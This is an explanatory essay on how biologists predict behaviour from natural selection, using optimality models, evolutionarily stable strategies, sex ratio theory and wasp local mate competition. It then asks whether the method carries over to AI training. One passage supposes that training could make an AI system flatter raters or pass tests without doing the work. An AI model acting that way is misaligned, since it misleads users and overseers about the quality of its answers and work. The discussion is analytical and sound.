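# Predicting behaviour from selection pressure in biology, and whether the method carries over to trained AI systems

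## How biologists derive predictions from natural selection

Evolutionary biologists often try to predict an animal's behaviour before observing it. They ask which behaviour would have left the most descendants in the conditions where the species evolved, and predict that one. They have used this method to predict how many sons a wasp will produce, how many eggs a bird will lay and when a foraging animal will leave a patch of food. Some of these predictions were accurate to within a few percentage points. Others got only the direction right, and some failed or fit the observations only after someone added to the theory.

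People who study artificial intelligence now reason in a similar way, inferring how a system will tend to act from what its training rewards. Whether the record of predictions in biology gives this method any support depends on how those predictions work.

### Selection and fitness

Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, uses a deliberately simple example. Every zebra in a population runs slowly until one fast zebra appears by mutation or migration. Lions catch it less often, so it leaves more offspring than the average slow zebra. If fast parents have fast offspring, the share of fast zebras rises each generation until it reaches 100 per cent. The change requires that the zebras differ, that the difference affects how many offspring they leave, and that offspring resemble their parents.

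Fitness is the expected contribution of a genotype (an individual's genetic make-up) or of a strategy to later generations, relative to its competitors. The actual contribution also depends on chance, so a slow zebra may leave more offspring than a faster one. Sober compares this to tossing two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7. The 0.7 coin can land heads more often if each is tossed ten times, but it almost certainly won't if each is tossed a thousand times. Chance is likewise more likely to override a difference in fitness when a population is small.

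If fitter variants replace less fit ones, and selection has had enough time, a biologist who can rank the variants by fitness can predict which will win without knowing the history. This justifies asking which strategy would do best in a given environment, but with two limits. First, the winner is only the best of the available variants. Zebras will not evolve machine guns, however useful these would be against lions. Second, the winner's success may not make the population better off. Suppose that fast zebras kick up more dust, and that lions find herds by looking for dust and then chase the slowest animals. A fast zebra still does better than a slow one in the same herd, so speed spreads, but every zebra's prospects worsen as it does. Sober therefore distinguishes predicting that the fittest phenotype (observable trait) will spread, as optimality reasoning does, from claiming that selection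 raises average fitness.

### Optimality models

Biologists can calculate a prediction with an optimality model. They list the strategies open to the animal, choose a currency (a measurable stand-in for fitness), and state the constraints, which are the limits of physiology, development, genetics or information that rule out some strategies. They need a currency because they can rarely count an animal's descendants many generations later. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik, 2008) describes the model's output as the trait value that would predominate if selection had enough time in the current environment to reach an equilibrium.

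In an invented example, a small bird must survive the winter and can carry between one and four grams of fat at dusk. With little fat it risks starving on a cold night, but more fat slows its take-off and makes a hawk more likely to catch it. The currency is the bird's chance of being alive in spring, which is its chance of escaping starvation multiplied by its chance of escaping the hawk.

| Fat carried | Risk of starving | Risk from hawks | Chance of surviving the winter |
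|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 2 g | 8% | 3% | 89% |
| 3 g | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| 4 g | 1% | 11% | 88% |

The model predicts that the bird will store three grams. The two risks form a trade-off, since reducing one increases the other, and the best strategy accepts some of each. A constraint can change the prediction. If midwinter days are too short for the bird to find enough food to store more than two grams, the prediction drops to two.

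The constraint changed the prediction as much as a different currency might have, and this is a weakness of the method. A biologist who predicts three grams and then finds birds carrying two can add the short day to the model afterwards and get a perfect fit. If separate evidence shows that the birds cannot gather more food, this is a real discovery. Without such evidence, the model has only been adjusted to fit the result. Much of the dispute over adaptationism, the family of views that give natural selection the central place in explaining traits, is about adjustments of this kind.

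### When the best strategy depends on the others

The bird's best fat reserve did not depend on how much fat other birds carried. Often, though, a strategy's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are, which biologists call frequency dependence. There may then be no single best strategy, so biologists look instead for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone in the population uses it. According to Van Cleve's *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (2023), Richard Lewontin brought game theory into biology in 1961, but few biologists took it up until John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the ESS in 1973.

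The definition is short. Write w(x, y) for the fitness that an individual playing x gets when it meets an individual playing y. The strategy x* is an ESS if, for every alternative y, one of these holds:

- w(x*, x*) > w(y, x*), so that the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- w(x*, x*) = w(y, x*) and w(x*, y) > w(y, y), so that the newcomer does equally well against residents but worse than they do when it meets its own kind.

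Van Cleve's example of two foragers shows how this works, with numbers invented here. If at least one of a pair searches, both eat, and the food is worth 4 to each. A lone searcher loses 2 in effort, while two searchers lose 1 each. Two searchers therefore get 3 apiece, a lone searcher gets 2 while its idle partner gets 4, and two idlers get 0. Idlers can spread in a population of searchers, because they get 4 rather than 3, and searchers can spread in a population of idlers, because they get 2 rather than 0. The ESS is to search with probability two thirds, because only at that frequency do searching and idling give the same average return, about 2.67. This is less than the 3 each forager would get if all of them searched. As with the dusty zebras, the stable outcome is not the best one for the group, so a biologist who had looked for whatever served the group best would have predicted the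 wrong behaviour.

### Relatedness and haplodiploidy

These calculations treat the other player as a random member of the population, but relatives are more likely than chance to carry the same gene. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more likely two individuals are than chance to share a gene by descent. In animals with two parents, and without inbreeding, it is one half between parent and offspring or between full siblings, one quarter between half-siblings and one eighth between first cousins. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* uses a more general form, often used in mathematical models. It divides the covariance between a neighbour's trait and one's own by the variance of one's own, which gives how steeply the neighbour's trait rises with one's own. The same derivation yields Hamilton's rule, named after William Hamilton, under which selection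 favours helping when rb > c, where b is the fitness the recipient gains and c is the fitness the helper loses. For example, selection favours giving up one offspring so that a full brother has three more, since half of three is more than one. It does not favour doing the same for a first cousin, since an eighth of three is less than one.

Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual system of sex determination called haplodiploidy, in which fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. A son therefore has no father and carries only one set of genes, all from his mother. A mother who has stored sperm can choose the sex of each egg by fertilising it or not, which makes these insects good subjects for testing theories about sons and daughters. Haplodiploidy also changes how closely siblings are related. Because a male has only one set of genes, all his sperm are identical, so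 his daughters share all the genes they get from him, which make up half of each daughter's total. They share each gene in the other half, from their mother, with probability ½. Full sisters are thus related by ½ + ¼ = ¾, more closely than a mother is to her own daughter (½), while a sister shares only a quarter of her genes with her brother.

### The phenotypic gambit

Nobody knows in detail how genes produce most behaviours. Biologists make predictions anyway by relying on an assumption that Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit in 1984. According to *The Altruism Paradox* (Yakubu, 2013), they proceed as if each animal carried a single copy of one gene, each strategy had its own version (allele) of that gene, and mutation were frequent enough to give every strategy a chance to invade. Grafen wrote that "taken literally the gambit is usually false", and he called relying on it a leap of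 faith.

Predictions from natural selection can fail because of how genes are inherited, as Sober's zebra example shows. Zebras carry two copies of most genes. Suppose the fastest zebras carry one copy of allele A and one of allele a, while AA zebras run at medium speed and aa zebras run slowly. On average, half the foals of two fast parents will be fast, a quarter medium and a quarter slow. The population therefore never becomes uniformly fast, even though selection keeps favouring speed.

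The main defence of the gambit is that such obstacles tend not to last. Van Cleve explains that a new allele can spread in a population stuck like this if it gives the highest fitness whether paired with itself or with either old allele, and once it has taken over, the obstacle is gone. Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others showed mathematically that, over a long series of such replacements, the equilibria that resist further invasion are those that produce an ESS. Hammerstein (1996) compared the process to a streetcar ride in which genetic detail largely determines the temporary stops and selection on the phenotype mainly determines the last one. The argument assumes that suitable mutations arise and that the environment stays stable in the meantime, neither of which a theorem can guarantee.

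Researchers also dispute how generally the phenotypic gambit holds. Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argued that the map from genes to traits can qualitatively change the evolutionary outcome, even in the long run. Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues, in *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, noted that the related assumption that phenotypic patterns reveal genetic ones had held up for highly heritable traits such as body form but remained controversial for behaviour. Yakubu objects that models of altruism give altruists and selfish individuals different genes, whereas he reads the field data as showing one genotype that produces either behaviour depending on circumstances. The gambit is therefore best treated as an assumption to be tested case by case. A successful prediction is some evidence that the genetics did not interfere with selection on that trait. If the prediction fails, the genetics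 remain one possible explanation.

### Four strengths of prediction

"The theory predicted the behaviour" can mean very different things, and the invented bird can illustrate four of them.

The least demanding prediction gives only the direction of an effect. For example, if hawks disappear from a wood, the birds there should become fatter. This can turn out false, but many models with different numbers would make the same prediction. Potochnik distinguishes a weak use of optimality models, which claims only that the model represents the part selection played, from a strong use, which claims that selection was the only important influence. Rough agreement with observation can be enough to support the weak claim.

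Biologists can compare species to test whether a predicted pattern holds across many lineages. For example, species that live among hawks should be leaner than species that don't. One lucky guess cannot produce such a pattern. But the cases are hard to count because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* points out, related species may have inherited a trait from a common ancestor. Ten lean species that descend from one lean ancestor are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

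An exact value is harder to predict. If the model says the bird should carry three grams and a biologist finds that it carries two, the difference needs explaining. On Potochnik's strong use, even a small discrepancy matters, because it suggests either that the model misdescribes selection or that something besides selection influenced the behaviour. A match is correspondingly impressive, provided that the biologist measured the currency and the constraints independently and did not adjust them to fit.

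The remaining kind of prediction concerns conditions that the lineage never met, such as a heated aviary with no hawks and unlimited seed. A biologist can easily calculate what would be best for the bird there, but theSult may be worthless as a prediction because the bird's ancestors did not evolve in aviaries. What the bird does depends on the mechanism it inherited. It may follow a rule of thumb, a simple behavioural rule that gives near-optimal results in the environment where it evolved, such as "eat more as the days shorten", or it may respond to the cold itself. In the ancestral wood, where short days and cold nights came together, both rules could have produced much the same three grams, so selection would have favoured neither strongly over the other. In the heated aviary, a bird that responds to day length would still fatten as the days shortened, but one that responds to cold would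 not. To predict whether a bird will fatten there, a biologist has to know the mechanism as well as the selection pressure. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, made a closely related criticism of standard optimality models, which leave out learning and other psychological mechanisms and so implicitly assume that these mechanisms never prevent the best behaviour.

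### The parallel question about AI

A modern AI system that writes text is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose outputs depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. They define a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad by some chosen measure, and calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. Then they shift all the weights slightly in those directions and repeat the process many times.

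Training usually begins with pretraining on a huge body of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The loss is low when the network gives the actual continuation a high probability. After pretraining, the network can continue almost any kind of text.

Reinforcement learning generally comes later. The system produces attempts, such as an answer, a program or a series of actions, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. The score may come from human raters, from another model that imitates their ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then updates the weights, again usually by gradient descent, to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Frankenhuis et al. (2019) recommended reinforcement learning to behavioural ecologists for studying how animals might solve problems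 too complex for the field's usual methods.

Both stages exert training pressure, meaning that they make some behaviours more likely to be strengthened than others. People use this pressure to infer dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way, including in new situations. For example, they argue that a system will become a flatterer if raters prefer answers that agree with them, or that it will look for ways to pass tests without doing the work if its reward depends on passing. People disagree about whether gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough for the biological record to bear on such arguments. The inferences also differ in strength, as the biological ones do. The prediction "more flattery than before" gives only a direction. A claim about what a system will do with powers or opportunities it never had in training is, like the aviary prediction,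 about conditions outside those that shaped the behaviour.

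## Why most species produce sons and daughters in equal numbers

Most animal species with separate sexes produce about as many males as females. Selection tends to produce this equal ratio because the value of a son to his parents depends on how many other sons there are. It does so even though a herd with few bulls would yield more calves from the same feed, since one bull can father the calves of many cows. Seger and Stubblefield note in *Models of sex ratio evolution* that people often hail the understanding of equal sex ratios as a triumph of evolutionary theory.

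### Darwin's attempt and Düsing's count

Charles Darwin tried to explain the equal ratio in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He imagined a species with too many males, some of them "superfluous and useless". He argued that pairs that happened to have fewer sons and more daughters would be more productive, their young would inherit the tendency, and the numbers would gradually even out. An excess of females would even out in the same way. In the second edition (1874), Darwin withdrew the argument and left the problem to the future.

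Darwin gave no clear reason for giving up his explanation. Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, points out that surplus animals of one sex must go unmated, and so be useless, only if every animal has a single partner. Yet Darwin knew that gorillas, chimpanzees and baboons were not monogamous, and he thought early humans probably hadn't been either. Any polygamous species with an even ratio was a problem for him. Frank (2002), in *A Touchstone in the Study of Adaptation*, also blames the assumption of monogamy, but suggests that Darwin gave up because he saw that his argument relied on maximising the number of breeding pairs, which benefits the species and not any particular parent. Seger and Stubblefield find that the argument lacked a step, because Darwin never compared parents by counting their grandchildren.

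Karl Düsing analysed the sex ratio in 1884, in what may be the first mathematical model in evolutionary biology. He started from the fact that every offspring has one father and one mother, so males and females have exactly the same total number of offspring. If one sex is rarer, its members must have more offspring on average than members of the other sex.

Suppose 10 males and 20 females produce 60 young. Each male averages 6 young and each female 3. A mother with four sons in that generation can expect 24 grandchildren, a mother with two sons and two daughters 18, and a mother with four daughters 12. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it spreads, and males become more common. Once there are 15 of each sex, still producing 60 young, every male and every female averages 4, so a mother of four can expect 16 grandchildren whatever the sex of her children. If males came to outnumber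 females, mothers of daughters would have more grandchildren than mothers of sons.

Düsing's example compares two mothers in a population with twice as many males as females. One has three times as many daughters as sons, and the other has three times as many sons as daughters. The first has 7/5 times as many grandchildren as the second.

An even ratio is an ESS under the second of the two conditions given earlier. In an evenly divided population, a mother who has only sons does no worse than anyone else. But if her strategy spreads, sons become more common and therefore less valuable.

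The argument holds whether or not the species is monogamous. Suppose that only one of the 15 males fathers all 60 young. If each male is equally likely to be the one that breeds, a son still gives his mother 4 grandchildren on average. Düsing also noted that reproductive success varies more among males than among females, but that this doesn't affect the average.

The argument therefore predicts an equal sex ratio even where most males contribute nothing to population growth. In 1966 the American biologist George Williams used this prediction to test whether selection acts mainly on individuals or on groups. He reasoned that if it acted on groups, they should produce more daughters than sons whenever they had room to grow. He reported that the well-studied species all had ratios close to one and counted this against group selection. According to Sober, this claim about ratios was wrong even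 by what biologists knew in 1966, since many insects produce far more daughters than sons, including wasps in which brothers compete with each other for mates.

### Equal investment

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, restated the argument in two pages of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) and changed what it predicts. Parents have limited food, time and effort for raising offspring, and a son may need more or less of these than a daughter. Fisher concluded that selection equalises the total resources devoted to each sex, so the ratio of sons to daughters depends on how much each needs.

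Seger and Stubblefield illustrate this with daughters that take twice as many resources to raise as sons, but the argument works equally well with the sexes reversed. Suppose a son takes 2 units of resources to raise, a daughter takes 1, and each mother has 12 units. If the population has equal numbers of each sex, a typical mother has four sons and four daughters. Sons and daughters have the same number of offspring on average, so a mother who has 12 daughters instead of this mixed brood of 8 gets 50% more grandchildren. Daughters therefore become more common until there are two for every son, and a typical brood is three sons and six daughters. Each son now has twice as many offspring as each daughter, which exactly offsets the extra resources needed to raise him. A mother then gets the same number of grandchildren from twelve daughters, six sons or the typical brood.

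In symbols, if *m* males and *f* females reach independence and cost *c*ₘ and *c*_f each on average, the equilibrium is

*m* × *c*ₘ = *f* × *c*_f.

Frank (1990), in *Sex allocation theory for birds and mammals*, uses "sex ratio" for the numbers of sons and daughters and "sex allocation" for the resources devoted to each sex. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter to raise, the theory predicts two daughters per son. A biologist who assumed that sons and daughters take equal resources would mistake that ratio for a failure of the theory.

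Deaths affect the predicted sex ratio at birth only if they happen while parents are still raising their young. Boys die more often in childhood than girls, so the average boy born receives slightly less parental care, and Fisher thought this might explain why human births include slightly more boys. If half of all young males instead die between leaving their parents and breeding, each survivor has twice as many offspring, so parents can expect as many grandchildren from a son as before. Fisher's account differs here from that of Düsing, who expected equal numbers at the age of reproduction.

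Seger and Stubblefield report that, in many studies of bees, wasps and ants whose sexes differ in size, the sex that takes more resources to raise tended to be rarer, as Fisher's argument predicts. Sex chromosomes can't explain this pattern across species, because these insects don't have them.

R. F. Shaw and J. D. Mohler put the argument into an equation in 1953. In its modern form, a parent's fitness is

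*W* = ½ (*m*/*M* + *f*/*F*),

where *m* and *f* are now the parent's own investment in sons and in daughters, and *M* and *F* are the population's averages. The equation also shows how strongly selection acts. If the population puts 49 per cent of its investment into males, a parent that divides its own equally has a fitness only 0.04 per cent above average, while one that produces nothing but sons is 2 per cent above. At 45 per cent, the advantage of the equal division rises to 1 per cent.

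### Why the even ratio alone is weak evidence

In mammals and many other animals, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. Half of a male's sperm carry his X and half his Y, so about half his offspring will be sons. This is enough to predict an even ratio without Fisher's argument, so observing one does little to support either explanation over the other.

The dispute is older than genetics. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot showed from 82 years of London christening records that boys outnumbered girls every year, and took this as evidence of divine providence. The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli objected that the records fit what one would expect if each birth had an 18/35 chance of being a boy. Abraham de Moivre answered that if births were like throws of dice with 18 white faces and 17 black ones, someone must have made the dice. In Sober's analysis, Bernoulli had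 identified the immediate mechanism, while De Moivre was asking what had set it up that way. The segregation of sex chromosomes is also an immediate mechanism. Selection for equal investment might explain why it exists or persists, but the ratio could also be a by-product of a mechanism that evolved for other reasons.

Experiments on species with sex chromosomes rarely help, because selection needs heritable differences to work on. Tai (2014), in *The extraordinary sex ratios in the splash pool copepod Tigriopus californicus*, lists several attempts to test Fisher's theory in these species that mostly failed for lack of genetic variation in the sex ratio. Better evidence is that roughly even ratios also occur in species that determine sex in other ways, and that most hermaphrodites divide their effort about equally between male and female functions. An even better test is to shift a population's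 sex ratio away from equality and see whether it returns.

### Populations that started away from equality

The Atlantic silverside is a small fish whose sex depends on both its genes and the temperature at which it develops. In *Evolution of a balanced sex ratio by frequency-dependent selection in a fish* (1990), Conover and Van Voorhees kept five populations for five to six years at constant temperatures that at first produced highly skewed sex ratios. The rarer sex increased in later generations until the ratio was balanced. The temperature stayed constant, so the ratio must have shifted because the fish's response to temperature changed.

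Alexandra Basolo studied the southern platyfish, which has three sex chromosomes, W, X and Y. Fish with XX, WX or WY are female, and those with XY or YY are male. Most matings produce half sons on average, but a WX female and an XY male produce only a quarter sons, and an XX female and a YY male produce only sons. Basolo could therefore use a population's mix of chromosomes to calculate how its sex ratio should change. *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability* (Basolo, 2001) reports that in her 1994 experiment, populations that started with unequal sex ratios evolved towards equality along the paths that computer simulations had predicted. Comparing these paths is a more demanding test than checking only the direction of change.

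The slowest of these experiments used a fruit fly, *Drosophila mediopunctata*. Some males of this species carry an X chromosome that gets into more than half of their working sperm, a phenomenon called meiotic drive, so they have more daughters than sons. Carvalho and colleagues, in *An Experimental Demonstration of Fisher's Principle* (1998), used it to create populations that were only 16 per cent male. Alleles that increased the proportion of sons then accumulated on the autosomes, the chromosomes other than X and Y. After 49 generations, the populations were 32 per cent male. The researchers estimated that reaching 49 per cent would take 330 generations, or 29 years.

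Shaw and Mohler's equation helps to explain why a population's sex ratio changes so slowly as it nears equality. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent that produces equal numbers of each is 86 per cent fitter than average when 16 per cent of the population is male, but only 15 per cent fitter when 32 per cent is male, and the advantage almost disappears near one half. A population can therefore have a clearly unequal sex ratio for a long time while changing exactly as Fisher's theory predicts.

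Carvalho and colleagues described their experiment as the first to satisfy all the assumptions of Fisher's model. Basolo disagreed, because neither they nor Conover and Van Voorhees had checked that sons and daughters take equal parental resources to produce. She had checked this in the platyfish and found no difference. Without that check, we can't be sure that Fisher's model predicts a ratio of one half in the species they studied. Her objection weakens both studies as tests of the exact ratio, but it hardly affects the finding that the rarer sex increased. In any case, the sex ratio in Carvalho's flies never got close enough to one half to test the exact value.

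Tai's own experiment shows how uneven the return can be. *Tigriopus californicus* is a tiny crustacean that lives in seaside splash pools. It has no sex chromosomes, and its sex is influenced by many genes and by temperature. Tai took lines that earlier researchers had bred for at least six generations to have mostly daughters or mostly sons, stopped selecting, and followed them for up to 17 generations. In some lines each generation replaced the last, while in others parents bred alongside their offspring. The table gives estimates from a model fitted to the data, along with the starting ratios for the lines whose generations did not overlap.

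| Origin and initial bias | Males at the start | Generations to within five points of 50%, no overlap | Generations with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguilar Point, Canada, mostly female | 18% | 5 | 13 |
| Aguilar Point, Canada, mostly male | 77% | 40 | did not move |
| San Diego, mostly female | 12% | 49 | 108 |
| San Diego, mostly male | 73% | 12 | 32 |

Figures above 17 are extrapolations. Seven of the eight treatments moved in the predicted direction, and overlap slowed the change, as Tai had expected. But the unselected lines from San Diego stayed mostly female, with no significant trend towards equality. Selection may have been too weak to detect in so few generations, or some of the theory's assumptions may not have held, and the experiment doesn't show which.

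### Which genes control the ratio

In Carvalho's flies, the driving X and the autosomal alleles that opposed it were both favoured because they left more copies of themselves. A father passes his X to his daughters and his Y to his sons. If he has five of each, each chromosome leaves five copies. An X that makes all ten offspring daughters leaves ten copies, as does a Y that makes them all sons. An autosomal gene passes to sons and daughters alike, so it leaves the most descendants when its carriers produce the rarer sex. According to Frank's history of the subject, Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that X chromosomes, Y chromosomes and autosomes favour different sex ratios. Düsing's and Fisher's result thus applies when autosomal genes in the parents control the ratio.

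Genes or chromosomes that bias the sex ratio in their own favour, called sex-ratio distorters, can spread even as they endanger the population. *X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution* describes an experiment with stalk-eyed flies in which a driving X quickly became more common in lines where the researchers paired each female with one male. The excess of females grew so fast that some lines would have died out if the researchers had not limited how skewed the breeding population could become. Where females mated with several males, the driving X fell to about the frequency found in the wild.

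To make a prediction, a biologist must therefore establish which genes control the trait, and in which animal they act, before counting the offspring. In ants, for example, both the queen and the workers can influence the sex ratio. When the queen has mated only once, the workers' relatedness to their siblings favours three times as much investment in sisters as in brothers. A biologist who knew only that selection acts on the sex ratio could defend an even ratio, a threefold bias or a population with almost no males, depending on which genes turned out to be in control.

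### Explaining the ratio without its history

Fisher's argument explains the even ratio without describing how a species reached it, whereas most explanations of an event describe what led up to it. In 1983 Sober called this an equilibrium explanation. It shows that a wide range of starting points would all have led to the same result, so it doesn't matter whether a species once had too many males or too many females. Similarly, the shape of a bowl is enough to explain why a marble lies at the bottom, wherever on the rim someone released it.

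To predict a species' sex ratio in this way, biologists still have to know that the parents' autosomal genes control the ratio, that offspring mate across a large population and that heritable variation exists. They also have to assume that enough time has passed, which is a substantial assumption given that the flies were estimated to need 330 generations.

A population's history can still affect features other than its sex ratio. In her 2001 study, Basolo set up two tanks of 104 platyfish each, half of them male, with a mix of sex chromosomes that her model predicted would stay constant. After 28 weeks the fish in the tanks were 47 and 49 per cent male, neither significantly different from one half. Yet XX females, which mature earliest, had risen from 4 per cent of the fish to 14 per cent in both tanks. Her simulations gave a curve of chromosome mixes that keep the sex ratio at one half,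 and a population disturbed from one point on the curve may settle at another. Fisher's argument predicts the sex ratio at every point on the curve, but Basolo would also need to know the population's starting mix and which fish matured first to predict which chromosomes the fish will carry.

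## Female-biased broods in wasps whose sons compete for mates

Fisher's argument assumes that a son competes for mates with males from the whole population, but in many small wasps sons compete mainly with their own brothers. The offspring of one or a few mothers grow up together in a fig or on a host insect and mate there, and then only the daughters fly off. In 1967 Hamilton called this local mate competition and worked out what proportion of sons selection should favour. His formula gives an exact proportion for each number of mothers, so biologists can test the size of the female bias as well as its direction.

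### Hamilton's formula

Biologists call a female that lays eggs in such a patch a foundress. Suppose *n* unrelated foundresses share each patch, lay equal numbers of eggs and produce the same proportion of sons, *x*. One of them then produces an extra son in place of a daughter.

She loses the grandchildren that the daughter would have borne, which we can count as 1. Her sons also lose a potential mate. They win 1/*n* of the matings in the patch, so this costs her a further 1/*n*. The extra son can expect (1 − *x*)/*x* matings, the number of daughters per son in the patch, but he takes 1/*n* of them from his brothers. At the stable proportion, the gain equals the cost:

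(1 − 1/*n*) × (1 − *x*)/*x* = 1 + 1/*n*, which gives *x* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023) reach the same result in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*. They write an expression for a foundress's total fitness and find the proportion of sons at which a small change makes no difference to it.

With two foundresses, the formula predicts that a quarter of the offspring will be sons. Suppose every foundress lays 10 sons and 10 daughters. If we count one point for each daughter and one for each mating by a son, each foundress scores 20. A foundress who switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters gets 15 points from her daughters. Her sons are a third of the males in the patch and win a third of its 25 females, so she scores 23.3 in total. Her neighbour, who still lays 10 of each, scores 26.7. The switch spreads anyway, because most of the competing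 foundresses are in other patches and still score 20. Once everyone lays 5 sons and 15 daughters, each scores 30, and a foundress who lays 4 or 6 sons scores slightly less.

As the number of foundresses grows, brothers compete with each other less and the predicted proportion of sons approaches one half, as in Fisher's theory. For a lone foundress, the formula gives zero, because every mating that an extra son wins would otherwise have gone to one of his brothers. But the derivation assumes that all daughters find mates, and none would without sons. Hamilton therefore predicted that a lone foundress should lay just enough sons to mate all her daughters. That number depends on how many females one male can inseminate, so a biologist has to measure it for each species.

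### The correction for haplodiploidy

Wasps are haplodiploid, and brothers and sisters often mate when few foundresses share a patch. If a female mates with her brother, their daughters inherit some of her genes through him as well as directly from her. Her sons have no father, so inbreeding doesn't change how closely they are related to her. Inbreeding therefore makes daughters more valuable to her relative to sons. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) gives Hamilton's 1979 correction, which multiplies the original formula by (4*n* − 2)/(4*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of foundresses.

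| Foundresses | Original formula | Correction | Predicted proportion of sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 6/7 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 10/11 | 30.3% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 14/15 | 35.0% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 38/39 | 43.8% |

The corrected formula assumes that every patch has the same number of foundresses. In nature the number varies, so the formula's term for competition among sons depends on how many foundresses are in the patch now, while its term for inbreeding depends on how many there usually were in earlier generations. For a fig with three foundresses, the predicted proportion of sons is therefore lower in a more inbred species. Allen Herre and Steven Frank both revised the formula in 1985 to allow for this.

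### Second foundresses in *Nasonia*

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, a female may lay more than 50 eggs on one host. Her sons cannot fly, so they stay nearby and compete for the emerging females, which typically mate once and then leave. Sometimes a second female lays on a pupa that another has already used. In 1980 John Werren predicted that the first female would lay mostly daughters and the second a larger proportion of sons.

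The second female's best sex ratio depends on how many eggs she lays. Suppose the first has left 10 sons and 90 daughters, and ignore the haplodiploid correction. If the second female lays only 10 eggs and makes them all daughters, she passes on her genes through 10 females. If she makes them all sons, they are half the males in the patch, and she passes on her genes through the 45 females they mate with. But if she lays 100 eggs, the sons in an all-male brood would mostly compete with each other, and her best brood has about 22 sons and 78 daughters. In this example, all sons is best for broods of up to about 14 eggs, and the best proportion of sons falls after that. The University of Maryland's *Parasitoid Sex Ratios* likewise gives 100 per cent sons as the best ratio for a second foundress with a very small brood.

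Werren concluded from his work on *Nasonia* that females adjust their broods in line with the theory. The order in which they lay sons and daughters helps explain how. Greeff and Kjellberg report that a first female lays at least three daughters before any sons, while a second female lays at least seven sons before any daughters. A second female who stops early therefore leaves only sons, as the theory predicts, without having to compare the two broods.

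The prediction is more complicated when broods in the same patch emerge at different times. Males from a later brood also compete with males that emerged earlier, so less of their competition comes from brothers. Shuker, Pen and colleagues extended the theory to this case, in which the best sex ratio depends on when and where a female lays. They confirmed the theory's assumptions in *Nasonia* before testing its predictions, which guards against adjusting the assumptions to fit the result.

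### Counting foundresses in figs

The wasps that pollinate figs offer a natural experiment. A foundress squeezes into a fig through a tiny opening, often losing her wings, and lays each egg in a separate flower. In many species she dies inside. Her sons later chew their way out of their flowers, mate with the females and cut a hole through which the females leave. Researchers can open the fig just before the females leave and count the dead foundresses and their sons and daughters.

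Hamilton's own counts, reported in 1979, also showed fewer sons than his formula predicted. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, consistently found a lower proportion of sons than earlier models predicted, though his observations strongly supported the prediction that broods have fewer sons where there is more inbreeding and more competition among brothers. He then examined the models' unrealistic assumptions and derived new predictions where he could. Herre, who compared several species in the same year, was more positive, and in 1997 he and his colleagues wrote of "accumulating support" for the theory. They joked that the data that fitted Hamilton's predictions worst seemed to be Hamilton's own. Foundresses of the species he had studied fight to the death, so some of the dead females he counted may have laid few eggs or none.

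Greeff and Kjellberg's review is less favourable. It covers 36 data sets on 25 species, and these support the predicted direction well, since the proportion of sons fell between one and two foundresses in only two of the 33 data sets that covered this step. But the proportion rose by less than the theory predicts. With two foundresses, it was too low in 16 of 24 species, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and with three, in 17 of 20 species, by 4.3 points on average. These errors are small next to predictions of roughly 20 and 30 per cent, but they are mostly in the same direction, so the reviewers concluded that the models leave out something important. They also point out that failing to find a significant difference from a prediction, as Herre had, does not prove that the prediction fits.

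Lone foundresses, by contrast, produce more sons than they seem to need. Across 39 species, they averaged 12 per cent sons, although judging by the largest broods, about one male to 24 females is enough. Extra sons may help females escape the fig. In *Kradibia tentacularis*, a lone male cuts an exit hole only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for four males, and females that can't get out die inside. Extra sons would also be useful if another foundress arrived later. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave the theory without an exact prediction for a lone foundress, which is the simplest case.

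For figs with several foundresses, Greeff and Kjellberg discuss eleven possible reasons for the shortage of sons and judge only four unlikely. Male larvae may die more often than female larvae, which would contribute to the shortage because the theory predicts the sex ratio of eggs, while researchers count adults. In *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, 23 per cent of male larvae died but fewer than 7 per cent of females. In a related species, females died more often, so this can't be accepted as a general explanation without data on many more species. Some figs may also contain two wasp species that look alike. A researcher who doesn't notice this will count too many competitors and expect too many sons. Independent evidence supports this explanation, because the data fit the theory better when researchers used DNA to separate the two species' broods.

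Averages also can't show what each mother did. Steven Orzack objected that the theory predicts individual behaviour, so testing it requires data on individuals, which most of these studies lack.

### Laying sons first

Most fig wasps that researchers have examined use a simpler method to match the formula than counting rivals. A foundress lays mostly sons first and mostly daughters afterwards, so anything that makes her stop early raises her proportion of sons.

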